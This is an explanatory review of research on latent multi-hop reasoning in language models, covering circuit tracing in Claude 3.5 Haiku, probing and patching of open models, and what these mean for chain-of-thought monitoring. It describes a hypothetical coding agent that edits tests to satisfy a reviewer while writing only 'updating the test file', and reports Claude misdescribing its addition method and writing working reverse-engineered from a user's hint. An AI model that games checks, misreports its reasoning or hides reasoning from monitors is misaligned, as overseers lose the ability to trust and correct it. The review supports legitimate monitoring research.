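# Latent multi-hop reasoning in language models and what it means for chain-of-thought monitoring

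## Reasoning steps that a language model does not write down

In latent multi-hop reasoning, a language model combines two or more facts without writing down any step between the question and the answer. The usual example is naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model can write "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers "Austin", or it can answer "Austin" immediately.

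Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completed it with "Austin", and the researchers found that it had represented Texas internally as an intermediate step. They could not have learned this from the output alone, because a model that had only memorized an association between Dallas and Austin would have produced the same word. The difference now matters in practice because developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading what their models write while working.

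### How a transformer produces the next word

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produces one new token at a time. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

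*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token's position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result. After twenty layers, the stream at the word "Dallas" is the sum of the word's initial vector and everything those layers added, so it can hold information that the initial vector did not, such as the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, only from earlier tokens to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately.

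A forward pass is one trip through the stack of layers, from bottom to top. It processes every position in the prompt in parallel. At the top, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model uses the scores to pick one. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the next pass on the longer text.

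To answer "Austin" immediately, the model has to complete both steps in a single pass. Some layers must get from Dallas to Texas, and later layers must get from Texas to Austin. Within a pass, information can move to later layers and later positions in the text, but never back to earlier layers. If the layers that could supply the capital of Texas all come before the layer where Texas first appears, the model cannot use them for the second step, even if it answers "What is the capital of Texas?" correctly when asked directly.

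Writing the word "Texas" removes this obstacle, because the new token enters the next pass at layer one and every layer is available for the remaining step. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a standard transformer, information can get from a later layer to an earlier one only through written tokens. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) compares this to jotting down your working on a hard math problem, since writing lets the model take a thought further than it could in one go.

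Writing out an intermediate step may also help a model in another way. A model usually learns its facts separately during training, so "Texas" is the output of one lookup and the input of another. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) hypothesizes that the internal form a model uses to produce a name is poorly suited to looking up facts about that name. If so, a model can have Texas in its residual stream and still fail to look up the next fact. Writing the token would solve this, because the model would then read "Texas" in the same form as in any other text.

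### Hops, bridge entities and shortcuts

Each step of fact lookup or inference is called a hop, and the Dallas question takes two. The unstated answer that links the two hops, here Texas, is called the bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. In their notation, a relation r₁ takes a starting entity e₁ to the bridge entity e₂, and a relation r₂ takes e₂ to the answer e₃, so that r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃. For the Dallas question, r₁ is "the state containing" and r₂ is "the capital of".

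A model can also answer such a question correctly without working out e₂, which researchers call a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Multi-hop reasoning would first find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But a model may answer "United States" without using the year, either because it so often saw Johansson's name with that country in training or because "United States" so often follows the phrase "the country of".

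The same doubt applies to the Dallas question, because plenty of text about Texas mentions both Dallas and Austin. A model may also use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time, as Lindsey and colleagues concluded Claude 3.5 Haiku did. So it can be more useful to ask how much the answer depended on the bridge entity than whether the model reasoned or memorized.

Language models often answer each half of a two-hop question correctly but fail the full question. Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap in 2023. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews the later work and describes failures that vary by subject area. In some of these failures, the bridge entity appears inside the model, but the higher layers do not use it.

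### Unwritten steps, filler tokens and misleading explanations

Phrases like "hidden reasoning" have several meanings. The simplest is reasoning within one forward pass, where the model answers a question without first writing any intermediate tokens. Lindsey and colleagues mean this when they write that Claude 3.5 Haiku takes intermediate steps "in its head". The number of layers limits how many steps the model can take in sequence in one pass.

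If a row of fifty dots separates the question from the answer, the model can do more computation before it answers. Dots used this way are called filler tokens. They carry no information about Texas, but each one occupies a position with its own residual stream, and every layer computes at every position. The extra computation still counts as latent reasoning because no intermediate step appears in the text.

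*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) separates parallel computation, where operations can all happen at once, from serial computation, where each operation has to wait for the one before. It puts an upper limit on the longest serial path that a transformer can run between one readable token and the next. The limit rises in proportion to the number of layers, but only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. On that analysis, a thousand dots could help a model look up many facts at the same time, but would do very little for a long chain in which each step depends on the last. If the model chose the dots itself and encoded a message in their number or arrangement, however, they would be written reasoning in a private code, a possibility that Korbak and colleagues also raise.

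A separate problem arises when a model writes out reasoning steps that misreport how it reached its answer. Anthropic's blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives a math example in which the text looks like a derivation. According to one reader's comment, Claude settles on the number that the calculation should reach and then finds steps that lead there.

If a model misreports its reasoning, something it did not write down produced the answer, though that may be as simple as copying a hint from the question. But unwritten reasoning does not always involve a misreport. A model that answers "Austin" without comment has misreported nothing, and an explanation can leave out steps without being false. Researchers also need different experiments to study each case. To measure what a model can do in one pass, they forbid it to write anything before the answer. To measure the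 effect of filler, they compare scores with and without the dots. Neither experiment reveals a misreport, because detecting one requires comparing the written steps with the actual causes of the answer.

### Why safety researchers care

A model's chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. At first, users obtained it by asking a model to think out loud. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write it at length before they answer or act. CoT monitoring means having a person or another model read that text to detect misbehaviour, so that someone can block the action or investigate it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, uses the broader term monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which observers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions,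 outputs and other available evidence.

A monitor that reads text cannot see a step that the model never wrote. For example, a coding agent repairing a faulty program may have access to two facts: the reviewer looks only at the test results, and the agent is allowed to edit the tests. If the agent writes that editing the tests would satisfy the reviewer, a monitor can catch it. But if the agent combines the two facts within a forward pass, its chain of thought may contain only "updating the test file". The monitor can still examine the edit, but it has lost the clearest sign of why the agent made it. Korbak and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can look benign if the harmful reasoning takes place in the model's internal activity. A clean transcript is therefore weak evidence of safety when the model could do the reasoning without writing it down.

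Looking up Texas without writing it down is harmless, but safety depends on how much of the reasoning behind a seriously harmful act a model could also leave unwritten. Korbak and colleagues expect that long serial reasoning has to pass through the text, which is their main reason for relying on monitors. They write that it is an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. Even on a hard task, the incriminating part of the reasoning might be short enough to stay inside the network, while the model writes out only the innocent part.

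Chain-of-thought (CoT) monitorability can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reported a "substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability compared with earlier models. According to a press report that Hashim describes, Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. These extra passes leave more room for reasoning steps between one token and the next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report and replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

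### How researchers look for steps that leave no text

A correct answer is poor evidence of latent reasoning if a shortcut could explain it. Researchers can therefore drop questions whose starting entity and answer appear together in published text, as well as questions a model could answer by guessing. From the remaining questions, they can learn how often a model combines facts it has, but not how it does so. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the developer's training data to confirm that the filter caught everything.

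Training experiments use invented facts so that a model cannot have already seen the answer in a text. If a model learns from separate documents that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, no text has paired Russ with Showing, so the model has to combine the two facts to correctly answer where Russ's spouse was born. Yang, Kassner and colleagues warn that this extra training can itself impair how a model learns and uses facts, so a failure in such an experiment may be weak evidence about how a model handles facts it learned in the ordinary way.

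Other researchers look inside the network for the bridge entity. In probing, they test whether the residual stream at some layer contains it, for instance by converting the intermediate vector into scores for words and checking how high "Stevie" ranks. Probing can establish that the bridge entity is present, but not that the model used it. To test whether the model used it, researchers patch in the internal state from a different question, or suppress part of the current state, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Circuit tracing maps a whole route from prompt to answer in an attribution graph, which shows which internal features (units of activity that stand for recognizable concepts) influenced which others. The graph describes an approximate copy of the model, so researchers have to check the hypotheses it suggests by intervening in the original. A successful case shows that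 the mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

Most of this work concerns two-hop questions, which are much simpler than a task like planning a cyberattack. Two other lines of work examine how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Theorists calculate the maximum number of serial steps an architecture can perform before it has to write a token, but this doesn't show how many of those steps a trained model uses. Evaluators turn off written reasoning and give current models increasingly hard tasks. They report a no-CoT time horizon, which is the time a human needs for the hardest tasks that the model still solves at a set rate. This measures capability directly but reveals little about how the model solves the tasks.

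The most direct evidence on safety comes from tests in which a model misbehaves in a staged setting and researchers count how often a monitor detects it. A monitor can score well because the model needed to write its reasoning down, or because the model wrote down reasoning it could have done internally. In the second case, the written reasoning could disappear with further training. Researchers are also trying to recover unwritten steps from the model's internal activity and translate them into words. With a reliable translation, a monitor would no longer depend on what the model writes, but researchers would first have to show that the translation accurately describes the model's computation.

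## Circuit tracing in Claude: from Dallas to Texas to Austin

Anthropic researchers published the Dallas result in a pair of papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Lindsey and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. Each of their attribution graphs covers one prompt and one output token.

### Replacing neurons with readable features

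The MLP layers of a transformer consist of units called neurons. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so a concept like Texas usually doesn't have a neuron of its own. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many of them.

Ameisen and colleagues get around this by training a second network to imitate the MLP layers, with features in place of neurons. They call it a cross-layer transcoder, and the one for Haiku has 30 million features. Each feature belongs to one layer, where it reads the residual stream. Its activity is

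a = JumpReLU(w · x)

where x is the residual stream vector, w is the direction that the feature detects, and JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. An active feature contributes to the imitated MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. The imitation at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here a(k) lists the feature activities at layer k, and the matrix D(k→ℓ) turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ.

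Training reduces the squared difference between the imitated and real MLP outputs and penalizes feature activity. Because of the penalty, only about 235 of the 30 million features are active at an average token, few enough for people to study. To label a feature, the researchers look at the text passages that activate it most strongly and the output words it promotes.

The imitation is far from exact. For Haiku, the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. When the researchers replaced the MLP layers of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of their test prompts.

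So when they study a particular prompt, they add a correction, called an error term, wherever the imitation differs from the real MLP output. They also record Haiku's attention patterns on that prompt and hold them fixed. With both changes, the copy produces exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the copy works the same way internally. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

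### From features to an attribution graph

With attention frozen, along with the scaling factors that the model uses to normalize its vectors, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. If a source feature s has activity a(s), and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to a target feature t, then the contribution of s to t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The total input to t is the sum of these contributions. For example, a Texas feature with a total input of 10 might receive 7 from Dallas features, 2 from features for the word "state" and 1 from an error term. The attribution graph has a node for each active feature, prompt token, error term and candidate output, and an edge for each contribution.

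Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers therefore estimate each node's total influence on the output, direct and indirect, and prune the least influential nodes. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

Lindsey and colleagues do the last step by hand, grouping features that play the same role in the prompt. Haiku, for example, has several features for different Texas-related contexts, including one for the state's law and government, and on this prompt they all represent Texas. The grouping is a matter of judgement, and another person might group the features differently. But they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

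### The Dallas graph

The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. Five groups of features matter most in the graph.

The "Dallas" group responds to the city's name. The "capital" group includes four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital", and others that respond to the idea of a capital in several languages, such as in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. The "Texas" group contains the features described earlier, none of which is specific to Dallas or Austin. The remaining groups make particular outputs more likely. The "say a capital" features promote the names of capital cities, while the "say Austin" features promote the word "Austin". One of the "say Austin" features responds to landmarks in central Texas, but on this prompt it mainly makes "Austin" more likely.

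In the graph Lindsey and colleagues drew, the Dallas features, with some help from "state", activate the features for Texas, the bridge entity in this two-hop route. The "capital" features activate "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features then jointly raise the probability of "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly by activating "say Austin".

But a shortcut edge also runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes on almost every prompt they examined.

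### Suppressing Texas, and replacing it

To test the graph on Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by setting their activity to −2 times its normal value.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features deactivated the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected. The model then gave other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Suppressing the "capital" or "say a capital" features made "Texas" the most likely answer. Suppressing the "state" features made little difference, leaving "Austin" at 91%.

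Suppressing the Texas features cut the probability of "Austin" from 98% to 6%, and no other answer rose above 11%. The Dallas features stayed fully active throughout, so the direct route from Dallas was not enough to keep "Austin" likely. But this doesn't cleanly measure the strength of the direct route, because setting the Texas features to −2 times their normal value both removes Texas and pushes the model away from "Austin", which those features usually support.

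In the more convincing experiment, the researchers replaced Texas with somewhere else. They ran Haiku on a matching prompt about Oakland, found the features for California, and returned to the Dallas prompt. There they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The prompt still said "Dallas", but the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with another state, a Canadian province, a country and an empire:

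| City in the other prompt | Features put in place of Texas | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorized link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain these answers. If the model had only that link, substituting California could have spoiled the answer but would not have produced California's capital.

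The suppression results count against the idea that California features simply make "Sacramento" more likely, as they would any Californian word, without any lookup of a capital. When the "capital" features were suppressed, the model said "Texas" instead of naming a city, so selecting the capital required the request for a capital as well as the place.

The replacements in the table that are not US states worked only when their features were set to eight times their activity in their own prompts. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these replacements may fit less naturally into the circuit. An intervention that strong shows how the later layers can respond to an unusual input, which may differ somewhat from how they behave in normal use.

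When the researchers intervene, they hold features at their altered values up to a chosen layer and let the model run freely only after that. Up to that layer, the direct effects on other features match the graph automatically, so they are not independent evidence for it. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which are the results reported above.

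### Addition, and Claude's account of it

Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Ameisen and colleagues traced the computation and found that it splits into parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum and ends in a feature for totals near 92. In another, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. The only number that fits both results is 95.

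The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for the final 6. The model then confidently answered 98, changing only the ones digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 instead gave 91. This counts against explaining the 8 in 98 as the last digit of 9 + 9, because the same reasoning would predict 92 in the second case. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

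Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph contains nothing like this method, which children learn at school. The researchers had also traced the answer "95" within this conversation and found the same features as for the bare sum, so Claude misdescribed the calculation it was asked about. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, as training shaped the addition circuit without any text describing it.

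The account of addition in *Circuit Tracing* may also be incomplete. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, points to other evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into many separate features, which then look like entries in a lookup table. The helix account does not involve carrying a 1 either, so Claude's explanation still looks wrong.

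How much this matters for monitoring depends on whether the model writes out its steps before or after it answers. Claude explained its method after answering, when asked. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to reach 95. The addition example shows that a model's description of its own method can be false, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often a chain of thought is false.

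The same circuit also supplies intermediate results. Haiku completed the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9", but when the context indicates that more steps follow, they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Like Texas in the Dallas example, the 9 is an intermediate result that the model uses but never writes.

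The model can also add numbers in text that gives a reader no reason to suspect it is doing arithmetic. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active on an academic citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was predicting the year of publication, which it can get by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

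### A diagnosis the model did not write down

The same method also found an intermediate step in a task that takes more expertise than naming state capitals or adding small numbers. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Haiku which one other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances", which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

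The graph contained features for preeclampsia, although the word did not appear in the prompt. These features received most of their input from the features for pregnancy and then blood pressure, and they promoted symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis. Features for an alternative diagnosis, gallbladder or bile duct disease, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's question was about loss of appetite, which would fit the alternative diagnosis.

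Haiku named preeclampsia in the rationale that followed its answer. In this case, a reader of the whole response would have learned the missing step, but only after the model had used it to answer. Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case, and their other medical examples were less clear. When Haiku suggested asking a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain, they could not tell from the graph whether it was comparing diagnoses.

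An unwritten step can also affect more than the next word. Haiku completed a rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", and the researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line changed from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit", so the planned ending had influenced the words leading up to it. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

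### How often a model works this way

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published cases are biased towards those the tools handle well.

The figure of a quarter measures how often the method succeeds, so the share of prompts on which Haiku reasons in steps could be higher or lower. A graph can fail because the model took a shortcut or because the transcoder never learned the relevant features.

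A better estimate requires many similar prompts and a model whose internals outsiders can inspect. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. By the time of the joint review, users of the public site Neuronpedia had generated over 7,000 graphs. According to the review, this work reproduced many of the original findings, though small models often gave less interesting results than Haiku.

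Labelling a graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours, so Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini do it. They wrote 100 two-hop questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country, and traced the answers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. GPT-5 mini identified a group of features for the state or country in 97 cases. The researchers found such features themselves in two others, and in the last case the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely. Both effects held whether the model had answered the question correctly or not.

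The intermediate step therefore appears in this model on nearly all questions of this kind. The result does not show how much each answer depended on the step, and capitals are an easy case because they appear very often in training text.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran the replacement experiment on a much larger scale. In the same small model, they tried to change the answer for each of the 50 states to the answer for every other state, 2,450 pairs in all. They succeeded on 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used the same number of random features from the same layers. They also let attention change during the intervention, which removes one doubt about Anthropic's version.

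This test is looser than Anthropic's, so the result supports the two-hop account less strongly than it first appears to. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo could replace the features for the city, the state, the capital, or any combination, and they counted the pair as a success if any combination worked. They also searched for a better strength when the standard one failed. Replacing the features for the final answer tends to change that answer, whatever happens to the state features. The 72.8% success rate therefore shows that the labelled features control the output, but it doesn't show that the model reached most of its answers through the state.

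Their results on other subjects also varied widely. They redirected 77.8% of pairs for questions about the author of a book containing a given character, 41.7% for the founder of the company that makes a product, and 18.9% for the first name of a painting's artist. Part of this variation may come from the method. Even among the states, some capitals were hard to produce because the model rarely chose them in the first place.

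Other teams have traced the Dallas question without Anthropic's kind of transcoder. *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from the raw neurons of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 53%, with "Oklahoma" at 22% and "Atlanta" at 12%, while steering several other groups left "Austin" at about 95% or higher. Because the group mixes the city with the state, this doesn't isolate the Texas step, but it shows that the dependence on place isn't an artifact of the transcoder.

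*MicroLens* (2026) reads the hidden states of another open model, Gemma-3-4B-it. At the last word of the Dallas prompt, Texas became readable at layer 23 and Austin only at layer 26, the order two-step reasoning would produce. But in one version of the replacement experiment, the model named the new state but not its capital. Haiku's clean switch from Austin to Sacramento may therefore depend on the model or on where in the network the researchers intervene.

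The results from Claude 3.5 Haiku and these open models are strong evidence that language models can infer the intermediate step, Texas, without writing it down. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is now two years old, and the open models are far smaller than a current frontier model, so these results are a poor basis for estimating how often a much stronger model reasons this way on a harder task.

### What attention contributed

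On the Dallas prompt, the model chooses its answer at the last word, "is", so attention has to carry information from "Dallas" to that word. The attribution graph shows what information moved, but not why attention moved it, because the researchers froze the attention patterns.

This may not matter much in the Dallas case, but in others the interesting computation happens in attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on that option's tokens but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

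The same gap affects a case that bears directly on chain-of-thought monitoring. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute on its own, and multiply it by 5. The user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that it had produced this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written working changed to match. A monitor reading that text would have seen an ordinary calculation. But the graph could not explain why the model attended to the user's hint, which may be the most important part for a safety researcher.

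Some newer methods also trace attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies one to Gemma-2-2B on the Dallas prompt. It reports that attention carries the notion of a state from "state" to "containing", then matches "containing" with "Dallas", using features for completing phrases that involve proper nouns. An attention head in layer 18 later moves "Austin" to the last word, where other components reinforce it. If that is right, Gemma had begun to select "Austin" before the information reached the last word, where the model produces its answer. An attribution graph with frozen attention would show this transfer but could not explain it.

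### What the error terms hide

The error terms represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They influence other nodes, but the researchers cannot interpret them or trace where they came from. Lindsey and colleagues write that error terms contribute significantly even to the graphs they chose to publish. The Dallas graph could therefore describe the Texas route accurately and still omit other routes to the same answer.

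Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled-letter request to write malware, and Haiku refused. They could not work out what had triggered the refusal, because almost every node in the graph on the scrambled words was an error term. The transcoder had learned its features from more ordinary text. This is a problem for using the method on misbehaviour, since people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write unusual prompts.

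The copy can also produce the right output through different steps from the original's. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for a short step than for a long sequence of steps.

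The length of a path in the graph also doesn't show how many layers the model used. For an analogy about Copenhagen, a version of the method with a separate transcoder for each layer found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them all into features at layer one. This makes graphs easier to read, but it also makes the number of arrows between Dallas and Austin a poor estimate of how much serial computation Haiku did.

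All of these problems get worse as the reasoning gets longer, because tracing loses information at each step and the losses compound. Lindsey and colleagues say their method fails on long internal reasoning chains, prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, and reasoning that does not come down to a single crucial word. A coding agent deciding whether to tamper with its tests would probably present all three difficulties, since its instructions and files run to thousands of tokens and it may form its decision over many of them.

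## Probing and patching the hidden states of open models

If a model's weights are public, researchers can work directly with its hidden states, without training a second network to imitate it. A hidden state is the residual stream vector at one token after one layer. Researchers can read this vector, or overwrite it and let the model continue its computation. Both take little enough compute to repeat on thousands of questions.

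### Reading and overwriting a hidden state

The logit lens takes the model's final step, which turns a vector into scores for tokens, and applies it to a hidden state h from a lower layer:

p = softmax(Norm(h) · W)

Here Norm is the model's final normalization, W is the matrix that produces the scores, and p is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. If "Stevie" ranks high in p at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", the state already contains something that points to Stevie Wonder. The logit lens produces single tokens, so it can test for "Stevie" but not for the full name. It also treats every layer as if it used the last layer's format, so it can miss information that a lower layer stores differently.

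*Patchscopes* (2024) introduced a method that uses the model itself to describe a hidden state in words. In one version, researchers write a second prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a bare "x". They replace the hidden state at "x" with the one they want to read, and the model continues the list. If it describes John Lennon, they conclude that the state encoded John Lennon. This method works at lower layers than the logit lens and can produce whole names. But it sends the state through the network a second time, and the model may retrieve further facts during that pass. For example, if the state encoded only the song "Imagine", the description could still mention Lennon.

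Neither method changes the original run. In activation patching, researchers overwrite part of one run with activations saved from another and see how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save a hidden state from the first run and paste it into the same layer and position of the second. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that state was enough to produce the change in that context. If the answer stays the same, the information that separates the two cases was somewhere else. Anthropic ran a similar experiment when it replaced Texas with California, but it changed selected features instead of a whole hidden state.

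### Testing each hop separately

Yang and colleagues, whose Stevie Wonder example appears above, ran the first large test of this kind. Their dataset has 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as those asking for the mother of a song's singer. They tested the two hops separately in Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

For the first hop, they defined an internal recall score as the log of the probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity, measured at the end of the phrase that describes it. The raw score means little on its own, so they compared pairs of prompts. If the model recalls Stevie Wonder, the score for "Stevie" should be higher after "the singer of 'Superstition'" than after "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". In the second comparison, both prompts name the song, so a loose association between the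 song and Wonder cannot explain the difference.

For the second hop, they asked whether stronger recall of Wonder makes the model respond more as it does to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₁ and p₂ are the model's output distributions for the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and H is cross-entropy, their consistency score is

consistency = −½ H(p₁, p₂) − ½ H(p₂, p₁)

A higher score generally means that the two outputs are more alike. The researchers then nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

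h(α) = h + α ∇recall(h)

A prompt counted as a success if consistency started to rise as α increased from zero. The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different starting entity | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

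These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a coin flip would pass each test half the time and the tests count only the direction of a change, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. When the researchers changed the starting entity, the 7B model passed both tests on 46% of prompts, against 25% by chance. But its pass rates on the separate tests, 71% and 64%, multiply to about 45%, so it passed both roughly as often as it would if the two results were unrelated.

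Results varied widely between types of question, which the averages don't show. For the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types showed strong evidence of both hops when the starting entity changed. The abstract refers to more than 80% of prompts, but the cut-off for both hops together was 64%, the product of two 80% cut-offs. Questions about the president of the country with a given anthem scored well on each hop at every model size.

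The first hop improved with model size but the second did not, and Yang and colleagues thought this might reflect a basic limitation of the architecture or its training. They note that they tested only one route, one layer at a time, so they may have underestimated how often the model reasons in two steps. Later models do get better at the whole task as they get larger. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked at four kinds of question for which a model knew each step. The share it still got wrong fell from 72% for the 1B version of Llama 3 to 39% for the 405B version, though nearly all of the improvement came by 70B.

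### When the second hop comes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the order of a model's layers could explain why it fails to combine two facts it knows. They wrote 82,020 queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To remove shortcuts, they dropped a query if the model still answered correctly with part of it missing, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared the queries a model answered correctly with those it failed despite knowing both facts.

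They used Patchscopes to look for Lennon in the hidden states at the end of "Imagine", and for Ono in those at the prompt's last word, "is". The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared, counting only the cases where it appeared.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, correct | Answer, correct | Bridge entity, failed | Answer, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 9.1 | 17.5 |
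| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 29.2 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 6.3 | 17.2 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average. To find out how information got from "Imagine" to "is", the researchers blocked attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time. Using this test and two methods of detecting Lennon at the last word, they found a transfer in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

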